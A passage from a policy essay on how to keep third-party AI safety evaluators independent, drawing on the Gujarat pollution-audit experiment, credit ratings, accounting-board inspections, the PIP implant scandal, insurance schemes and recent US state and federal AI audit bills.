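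Even a good whistleblower law mostly compensates people after they have lost their jobs. A narrow one may not compensate them at all, as the examiner Carmen Segarra found when she sued the New York Fed.

### Giving AI safety staff official standing

A regulator could give perhaps a dozen employees at each developer a status like that of Boeing's representatives. These employees might certify that the company ran the tests its safety framework requires, that it released the same version it tested, and that its monitoring software was switched on. An insider can answer these factual questions in an afternoon, while an outsider might need weeks. Whether a model is safe enough to release is a matter of judgement, and the aviation record is a good reason not to delegate that decision.

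The company should not be able to dismiss such a person, demote them or cut their bonus without giving the regulator its reasons in writing. No one would have to publish confidential personnel files. In the OpenAI case, an official could have read the investigation, interviewed the three researchers and decided whether the company's reason was genuine. Honest employers would lose little, since a developer that had caught a real leaker could show its evidence within days.

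Delegated staff would also need a channel that records their messages with the regulator and outside evaluators. Korbak defends disappearing messages as a basic security practice, which is reasonable for private conversations. But an employee who uses them can't prove that he kept the company's secrets. American financial regulators have fined banks and brokers more than $2 billion since 2021 for letting staff do business on messaging apps without keeping the messages. A channel that stores every message for both the company and the regulator would protect trade secrets better than Signal does, and the next person in Korbak's job could use the record to answer an accusation that he said too much.

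## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A company that chooses and pays its outside evaluator can threaten to hire someone else next time, which puts much the same pressure on the evaluator as the threat of dismissal or a smaller bonus puts on an employee. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from an experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

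Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, sample the plant's smoke and waste water, and report the readings. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and risked losing their certificates if they filed a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

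Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants in two industrial regions. They randomly placed 233 of these under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
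- A central pool, rather than the plant, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

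The researchers also sent the colleges to repeat measurements at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for fine particles in smoke, but 59% of the repeat measurements were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

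The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Assuming that auditors never reported a clean plant as dirty, the figures imply that roughly 35% of violations reached the regulator under the old system and 86% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported higher pollution at the plants that had not hired them. The auditors' character and training were the same in both places, so the improvement came from their incentives.

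Plants under the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. The estimate is somewhat fragile because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system raise it. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

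Better auditing could change what plants did because the regulator was already willing to act against them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants at least once.

The experiment cannot show which part of the new system caused the results. Random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements all began together. Pay for accuracy was added a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported rose sharply at that point, which suggests a separate effect. But no comparison group received the other three parts without pay for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant can bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeats the measurements, and an auditor who faces repeat measurements can still profit from a reputation for leniency if the plants do the hiring.

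An AI regulator could not copy all of this. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year that could do roughly the same job, whereas only two or three AI evaluators may be able to test properly for a given risk. Repeating the work is also harder. A second evaluator can rerun a hacking test if the developer keeps a frozen copy of the model, but no instrument measures whether a company's monitoring is good enough. If evaluators earned more for agreeing with each other on such questions, they might learn to give the conventional answer. The warning about price is easier to apply. An evaluator whose budget would not cover the staff and computing that its tests need is probably not running them properly.

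### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but since the 1970s the big agencies have mostly charged the issuers, the companies and banks that sell the debt. An issuer can approach several agencies and hire the one that offers the highest rating. Before the financial crisis, banks used this system to get high ratings for securities built from bundles of home loans. The commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis found that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

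Bad models and a nationwide fall in house prices explain part of this failure, so the downgrades alone don't prove that the payment system was to blame. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to testing whether it was. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that within a single agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings judged one kind of complex security more accurately than the staff who handled new business. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

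Governments responded with mild reforms. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to charge for their work up front, so that they would earn something even if the issuer chose a rival. This made the fee less dependent on the rating, but the agency still wanted the issuer's future business. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to securities of this kind, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law required a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the idea.

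In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) consider issuer-paid credit ratings the closest analogy to AI developers funding their own evaluators. The AI market may be even worse in one respect, because it has so few developers that an evaluator who depends on their fees cannot easily afford to lose one as a client.

### Accenture at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing Anthropic's safeguards. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying for the work directly, because of its "importance and urgency". Anthropic acknowledged that independent evaluation had no settled funding system, and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

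Accenture's other business with Anthropic creates a larger conflict of interest than the evaluation fee. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of evaluators, says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, a condition Accenture plainly seems to fail.

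It would probably fail the American rules for financial auditors as well, though no such rules apply to AI evaluators. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rules also forbid most direct business relationships between an auditor and its client.

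Accenture has revenue of about $70 billion a year and thousands of other clients, so it can survive Anthropic's displeasure far better than a small nonprofit could. A scandal would also hurt its reputation, but concern for reputation did not prevent Arthur Andersen's failures in auditing Enron, and the partnership with Anthropic may be worth much more to Accenture than the evaluation fee. Even if Faculty's staff do excellent work, outsiders will learn less from a favourable report by a business partner than from the same report by a firm that would lose nothing by criticising Anthropic. Anthropic could reduce this doubt fairly cheaply by letting an outside body choose a second evaluator to repeat a random share of Faculty's tests.

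### Donors and free access

METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, is funded mainly by donations. CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. It accepted no payment from OpenAI for its report on the attack. Tom's Guide reports that METR assessed Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement.

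Refusing the fee removes one source of pressure, but OpenAI still chose METR and could have chosen another evaluator or none. METR also needs things that donors cannot give it, above all access to unreleased models. Developers have also given evaluators free computing credits, which amount to payment in kind.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of 12 African AI evaluation projects, treats a grant as money the evaluator controls until it runs out. It treats credits from a technology provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. Evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on others for computing, data, funding or model access never reached more than partial independence. That result follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes the ability to repeat and sustain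 the tests. Still, an evaluator that cannot repeat a test without the developer's permission is in a weak position if the developer disputes the result.

An evaluator can have a conflict of interest even if it takes no money from the company it evaluates, because donors have interests of their own. Some of the largest funders of AI safety work were early investors in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led its first big funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, took part. A donor with such a stake gains if Anthropic's models get better reports than its rivals' models. A donor who fears a catastrophe may prefer alarming results about every developer, since these make the cause look more urgent. These biases need not cancel out, because an evaluator could exaggerate the danger of AI in general while going easy on one company. None of this shows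 that METR has done either.

Donations are also unpredictable and too small to support a large evaluation industry, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Some evaluators have turned to investors instead. Vals AI, a startup that tests how well models perform industry tasks, raised $40 million in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year, according to CNBC. A company like this will eventually need paying customers and will have good reason not to offend the biggest ones.

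### A levy or a government budget

Under a levy, every developer pays into a fund that pays the evaluators, so no single developer can punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. The Tech Policy Press plan would have frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would help to start. If the Forum also had a say in how the fund spent its money, the arrangement would do less to counter a bias that all the developers share, such as a preference for quick and undemanding tests, than to counter pressure from a single developer.

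Nguyen and colleagues would let developers pay for shared testing tools, but they argue that only neutral money should pay for the work of deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. They would also put multiyear funding and access to models, including those the company uses only internally, into the same agreement, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either. This deals with a weakness of an ordinary levy, which guarantees an evaluator's income but not its access to the model. Without that access, the evaluator can't do much with the money.

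A levy need not be expensive. If eight developers split METR's $71 million equally, each would pay about $9 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes regulating companies once their yearly training costs reach $100 million, and each developer's share would be less than a tenth of that.

Paying evaluators from the state's ordinary budget shifts financial influence over them from developers to politicians. A government that wants faster AI development can cut their funding without openly contradicting any finding. A levy set by law as a share of each developer's training costs would be harder to cut quietly, particularly if the regulator collected it and spent it on evaluators without needing yearly approval. Developers would still lobby over the rate, but they would have to do it in public.

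### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have also tried to write rules for themselves. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum published a standard and checklist called AEF-1 in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members, including METR and the research organisation RAND, and notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

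AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. In Adan and colleagues' summary, evaluators need enough time, enough computing power for exploratory tests and enough access to the model, including at least the freedom to ask it anything. They also need control over the scope, methods and presentation of the results.

Its rules on conflicts of interest rely heavily on disclosure. Under Section 2.2, the system provider, meaning the company under evaluation, must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Under Section 2.4, the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Specific questions cover equity stakes, including those of the developer's competitors, and whether anyone on the evaluation team also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

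### Bak-Coleman's objections

Joe Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist, thinks these rules give a false impression of independence. His first post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traced the donors, board members and former employers that the forum's members share. The head of one evaluator, for example, had been an adviser at OpenAI and had run a philanthropic organisation's AI programme. After some people involved in the forum pointed him to AEF-1 in reply, he wrote *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which criticises the text of AEF-1.

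The shared careers are weak evidence of biased findings, because few people know how to evaluate a frontier model and many of them learned at a developer or with a safety donor's funding. But his objections to the standard are specific enough to check.

**Recent jobs and job offers.** The employment question covers only simultaneous work, so an evaluator who left OpenAI last month or has an offer from it can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal PNAS, which asks about competing interests over the previous 48 months. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the answer to the employment question was "No" although one evaluator was talking to Anthropic about a job. However, Bak-Coleman's link for this leads to METR's own report, which disclosed the talks, as the general duty in section 2.4 requires, even though the employment question did not cover them.

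His example from May 2026 is more damaging. METR's report on several developers, including OpenAI, credited a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, but its AEF-1 checklist did not mention the researcher's old job. The forum could fix the question in one sentence. Disclosure is probably too weak a remedy for job negotiations anyway. American law generally bars federal officials from working on a matter that affects the finances of a company they are negotiating a job with, and evaluators could adopt the same rule.

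**Control by a competitor.** Section 2.2 forbids control by the company under evaluation, but not by its rivals. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them. Bak-Coleman concedes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

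**Relatives and donors.** Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gave his shares in an AI company to his sister and takes money from the charity of his father, who also invests in the company. He reads the checklist as having no specific question that would catch these ties. The general duty to disclose potential conflicts is broad enough to cover them, but people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, and an evaluator may not know what its donors own. The evaluator could ask every large donor to declare any stake in a frontier developer and publish the answers.

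An evaluator that wants to be invited to test the next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently. Bak-Coleman is right that AEF-1 cannot deal with this, and neither could any other code that evaluators wrote for themselves, because the developer sends the invitations. This problem is more serious than the gaps in the checklist, since it affects even well-funded and scrupulous evaluators. Someone outside the company has to guarantee the evaluator's access for several years, whatever the evaluator finds.

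In the forum's defence, AEF-1 claims only to set minimum conditions, and the forum's later letter is stricter about ownership and outside business. The better disclosure rules that Bak-Coleman wants would add little burden. But disclosure mostly helps readers judge how far to trust a report. In Gujarat, everyone knew who paid the auditors, yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

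### Compulsory insurance

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers article republished by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, objects to bills under which developers would choose and pay licensed verification organisations. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated the risk.

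To set a developer's premium, an insurer can send in its own specialists or hire an evaluator. It can then raise the premium or refuse cover if the safeguards are poor. If the law bans uninsured training, being refused cover is much like losing a licence. A developer might still shop around for a lenient insurer, as issuers shopped for ratings. But a lenient insurer has to pay the claims, while a rating agency that was too generous kept its fee even when the borrower defaulted.

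The Institute for Law & AI also argues that insurers can have a stronger reason to invest in safety than the people they insure. A fireproof house protects the houses around it. Its owner gains nothing from the neighbours' safety, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. Some historical evidence supports this. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured, and insurers paid for early testing of electrical equipment. However, boilers exploded often enough for an insurer to learn which ones were dangerous, while an AI insurer would have no comparable record of catastrophes.

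Insurers also care only about losses they might have to pay, and a very large disaster can exceed what a policy covers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $20 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. On average it prevents $100 million of harm a year, five times its cost. But if the policy pays out at most $5 billion, the safeguard saves the insurer an average of only $5 million a year, so the insurer has little reason to insist on it. The policy would have to cover at least $20 billion for the insurer's saving to match the cost.

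Liability law further narrows the insurer's interest. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that under current law, AI developers are liable only if they neglected well-established precautions that victims can prove would have prevented the harm. There may be no well-established precautions against the newest dangers. Compulsory insurance would do little here unless the law first made developers liable for more of the damage they cause.

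Insurers may not want the business. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their cover for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes much of this reluctance to insurers' inability to see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. That concern applies mainly to the thousands of businesses that use AI, and a law could give insurers the right to inspect a handful of developers. But CSIS also notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the checks that would have let insurers reduce risk rather than just price it. Under a compulsory scheme for AI, insurers could likewise charge everyone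 high premiums and inspect very little.

The state could step in if private insurers did not offer cover. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme in which developers pay a fee for each training run according to its risk, and part of the money funds safety research. He recommends basing the fee on "effective compute", roughly the computing power adjusted for better algorithms. This would be simple to administer, but a fee based on computing power alone would give careful developers no discount, and the government would still need evaluators to identify them.

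A different design would make investors bear the largest losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to issue catastrophe bonds as a condition of their licence. Investors put up money in advance and earn interest, but lose the money if a defined disaster happens. The money is held in a separate fund, so it is available even if the developer goes bankrupt. The public could also see from the bond prices how risky investors thought each company was, though investors would be guessing unless evaluators could publish their findings.

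Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses making developers share liability for each other's disasters, which would give rivals a reason to monitor one another. American nuclear power works partly this way. Reactor owners must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more, all of them contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. After Three Mile Island, they set up an institute that inspects its members' plants, and its grades affect the price of their property insurance. Frontier developers have many more secrets to keep from each other than electricity companies do, so they would probably need a neutral inspector. The American government also kept its own resident inspectors at the plants rather than relying on the insurers alone.

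## Licensing the evaluators

A government that lets developers choose and pay their own evaluators can still decide who may do the work. It can set entry requirements, check samples of the evaluators' work, and withdraw the licences of those who do it badly. This appeals to a small regulator, because a few evaluators are easier to watch than everything a developer does. Company auditors in the United States have worked under such a system for more than twenty years and certifiers of medical devices in Europe for about thirty, with very different results.

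### The board that inspects auditors

Before Enron collapsed, the big American accounting firms reviewed each other's work every three years, almost always favourably. Deloitte gave Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, a clean report around the time of the bankruptcy. In 2002 Congress gave the job to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It is a nonprofit corporation under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and public companies fund most of its work through a fee based on their size.

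An accounting firm must register with the board before it can audit a public company. Inspectors make yearly visits to firms with more than 100 such clients and visit smaller firms at least once every three years. They pick some audits at random and others that look risky, then read the auditors' working papers and question the team. If a firm approved a company's accounts without enough evidence, the board reports this publicly but leaves out the company's name. The board keeps criticism of the firm's quality controls secret for a year, and permanently if the firm fixes the problem in that time. The board can fine a firm, ban individual accountants from auditing public companies, or revoke the firm's registration.

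Companies still pay their auditors, although the 2002 law gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors. The board's record is therefore useful evidence of what inspecting auditors can achieve while their clients still pay them.

### Whether inspection improved audits

Some of the best evidence on whether inspecting auditors improves their work comes from countries that refused inspections. A foreign company listed in the United States needs an auditor registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but several governments, including China's, refused to let the board inspect firms on their territory. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not. Those open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive, reported serious weaknesses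 in clients' internal controls more often, and let clients manipulate their reported profits less. All the companies were subject to the same American securities law, which makes this comparison more convincing than one of audits before and after the board was created in 2002. But countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways that affect audits.

China allowed the board's inspections after a 2020 law put Chinese companies at risk of removal from American exchanges. In 2022 the board inspected eight audits by KPMG's firm in mainland China and PwC's in Hong Kong, and found serious deficiencies in seven.

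Inspection also drives out weak firms. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the 2002 law, and that their work had been worse on average than that of the auditors that stayed. Inspection seems to increase investors' trust in companies' figures too. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news once the board had begun inspecting a company's auditor.

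Clients responded less, and Lennox and Pittman (2010) found no sign that they moved their business away from firms with bad inspection reports, perhaps because the board kept its most useful criticism secret. Inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024, though the rate at the four biggest firms was about half that. Because inspectors look for risky audits, these figures overstate how common bad audits are.

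Firms can also cheat on inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, people at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, partly through a former board employee KPMG had hired. They then went back over the work on those audits. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle this and a separate case of cheating on training exams. An AI regulator should expect similar cheating if evaluators can find out in advance which of their tests it will repeat.

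A regulator that finds bad work may not withdraw the licence promptly. In May 2024 the SEC shut down BF Borgers, an auditor with hundreds of small clients, for what it called a massive fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings. The board's inspectors had already found deficiencies in every audit they reviewed in their latest inspections of BF Borgers, according to press reports, but the firm had kept its registration and continued to win clients.

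### Two attempts to weaken the board

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its duties to the SEC, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the measure did not belong in a budget bill, and the Senate dropped it. In July the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, asked the board's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she did. In January 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner at the accounting firm EY, as the new chair, along with three other new members. It also approved the board's 2026 budget of about $362 million, roughly 9% less than the year before.

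Supporters of abolition reasonably argued that the SEC could do the work without a second bureaucracy, but the inspectors' expertise took two decades to build and might not survive a merger. The episode also shows that licensing is vulnerable because a government can weaken every evaluator's incentives at once by replacing their inspectors, even if it leaves the standards for evaluators unchanged.

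### The breast implants that passed inspection

In Europe, private certifiers called *notified bodies*, rather than a central agency, certify medical devices before sale. National governments approve these certifiers, and a manufacturer may hire one from any member state. The certifier checks the manufacturer's quality system and, for the riskiest devices, the design. The manufacturer can then sell the device throughout the European Union.

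Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants under a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German testing group. PIP had approval to use a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years it filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel of its own. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times and announced every visit in advance. Before the auditors arrived, PIP's staff removed the industrial gel and prepared records that showed only the approved one. The auditors never examined an implant or looked at PIP's business records. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

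A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison. The certifier's liability to patients was harder to decide. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim because TÜV Rheinland had received no such evidence. In another case in 2020, the same court held that patients could in principle sue a notified body.

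French courts were harsher, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The claimants' lawyers had pointed out that PIP bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold, which anyone comparing the two figures could have seen. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too, which was plainly true, but a certificate is of little use if it is reliable only when the manufacturer is honest.

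### What Europe changed in 2017

A European regulation adopted in 2017, which took effect for most devices in 2021, dealt with almost every weakness that PIP had exploited. It requires notified bodies to audit each manufacturer at least once a year and to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, during which they test samples. For the riskiest devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material a manufacturer bought matches the number of devices it made.

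AI evaluators could similarly compare a developer's records of computing power with the training runs and tests it has disclosed. The two should roughly match. A large unexplained surplus of computing power might mean that the developer has trained a model it has not disclosed.

The regulation also tightened control of the notified bodies that certify devices. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* had made up a dangerous hip implant and found a notified body willing to approve it. Governments must now assess each organization that applies to become a notified body together with experts from the European Commission and other member states, so that no country can quietly license a lenient one. They must then check each notified body every year and reassess it fully every few years. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same device, and must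 disclose earlier applications.

The new entry requirements led to a severe shortage of certifiers. Europe had roughly 80 notified bodies for medical devices around the time of the scandal, but only about 20 had qualified under the new regulation when it took effect. Manufacturers waited many months for an assessment, and some threatened to withdraw older products. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline for most existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, and at the end of 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen parts of the regulation. The entry requirements were probably right, but the EU should have given certifiers time to qualify before it required manufacturers to use them.

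### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed in 2019 that governments create a market in regulation itself. They developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). It works as follows:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods would achieve those outcomes.
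3. Each company must buy regulation from one of them, but may choose which.
4. The private regulators write detailed rules, monitor their clients and compete on cost and quality.
5. The government measures the outcomes and withdraws the licence of a regulator whose clients do badly.

A private regulator can pay engineers more than a government can, and has a reason to invent better tests because cheaper or less disruptive ones will attract clients. Officials would only have to measure whether a company had succeeded in securing its models and testing them for dangerous abilities, rather than decide how it should do so.

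The government can compare private regulators' results for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents to count. It cannot do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, so it ends up judging the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise it had hoped they would provide.

Most AI bills use a less ambitious model, the independent verification organisation, which is a private body that certifies developers but does not write a whole set of rules for them. AI Frontiers traces the idea from Hadfield's work through Dean Ball's proposals for private governance to model legislation by Fathom, a nonprofit. Connecticut passed a pilot scheme in 2026 that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five such organisations. Certification by one of them would give a developer some help in court, but not complete protection from lawsuits.

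### Which governments approve evaluators

The main American schemes and the EU's code of practice for AI differ in who approves the evaluator and whether a developer has to hire one.

| Scheme | Who approves the evaluator | Must developers hire one? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A state agency | No | Agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors register with the same agency | No | 1 January 2029 |
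| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | Yes, every year | 1 January 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (a bill) | A Commerce Department official | Yes, if they are very large | A year after the first suitable evaluator gets a licence |
| EU code of practice | Nobody | Signatories promise to, with exceptions | In force |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California bills on 9 September 2026. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designating verification organisations. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, employs enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest, and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. Applicants must also describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use.

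Once designated, an organisation must report each year on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing organisations, taking into account misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity. The law does not set up regular inspections of the organisations' work, so the agency may hear about bad work only after an accident or a complaint.

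An earlier version of SB 813 would have given developers protection from lawsuits if they met a private organisation's standards. Under the final version, an audit counts as relevant evidence in court but does not settle the case. This removes a dangerous incentive for companies to seek the easiest certificate they could get. It also leaves developers with little reason to hire a verification organisation, unless customers or insurers start asking for verification. An earlier version described in a California State Assembly analysis would also have created a specialised AI standards and safety commission. Without that commission, the existing agency will need to hire people who understand the field.

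AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors (official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). From 2029 nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a voluntary test of a model's hacking ability would probably not count. Auditors must sign a statement that they followed the law, and may not retaliate against whistleblowers on their own staff. The public can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

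Registered auditors may not seek or accept work with a company while they are auditing it. This rule would bar an evaluator from holding job talks with the company during an audit. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard only requires the evaluator to disclose such talks. Legislators weakened the rule from an earlier draft, which would have banned auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version covers other conflicts of interest only with a general ban.

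Such a register is fairly cheap to run. The agency put the cost of an earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

### Compulsory audits without a licence in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to have their compliance with its safety rules independently audited every year. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The audit report must name the people who did the audit, explain their methods and disclose their conflicts of interest.

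No official approves the auditor in advance, and the act does not provide for inspections of auditors' work. The state is entitled only to a copy of the audit report with the developer's redactions, which makes a poor audit hard to recognise. The meaning of "financial interest" is also open to argument. A consulting firm that owns no shares in a developer but runs a large joint business with it, as Accenture does with Anthropic, might claim to qualify as an auditor.

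According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the 2028 start gave the field roughly a year and a half to build auditing capacity. That lead time is sensible, but California will not register auditors until a year after Illinois developers have to start hiring them. Once California's system is running, Illinois could solve part of its problem by accepting only auditors that another state has approved.

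### The FRONTIER Act

The strongest American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would combine a compulsory audit with a federal licence. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the bill's sponsors. They introduced it on 23 July, and it was still in committee in early September. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that part of the industry had complained of an "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft.

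A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verification organisations. Each applicant would submit a plan covering its tests, its staff, how it would make a developer correct a problem, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding the applicant independent of the AI industry and every element of its plan adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise on granting and revoking licences.

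A developer would need a licensed organisation only if its revenue exceeded $5 billion and it had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past three years. The organisation would continuously assess the developer and its models, including those used only internally, and report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. Smaller companies that had spent at least $1 billion would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois, and the auditor would not need a licence.

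The bill provides fairly well for checking the evaluators' work. The Under Secretary could see the full reports and the evidence behind them, and could order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, much as engineering colleges repeated auditors' measurements in Gujarat. Because there are only a handful of very large developers, the government could repeat part of every assessment, which the accounting board could never do for thousands of companies. However, the bill does not require any fixed share of assessments to be repeated, so a busy official may order repeats only after something has gone wrong.

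Its test for developers is much weaker. The verification organisation must decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest organisations could disagree widely, because nobody can measure the benefits or the risk with any precision. Americans for Responsible Innovation would leave this judgement to the government, which at least has to answer to voters.

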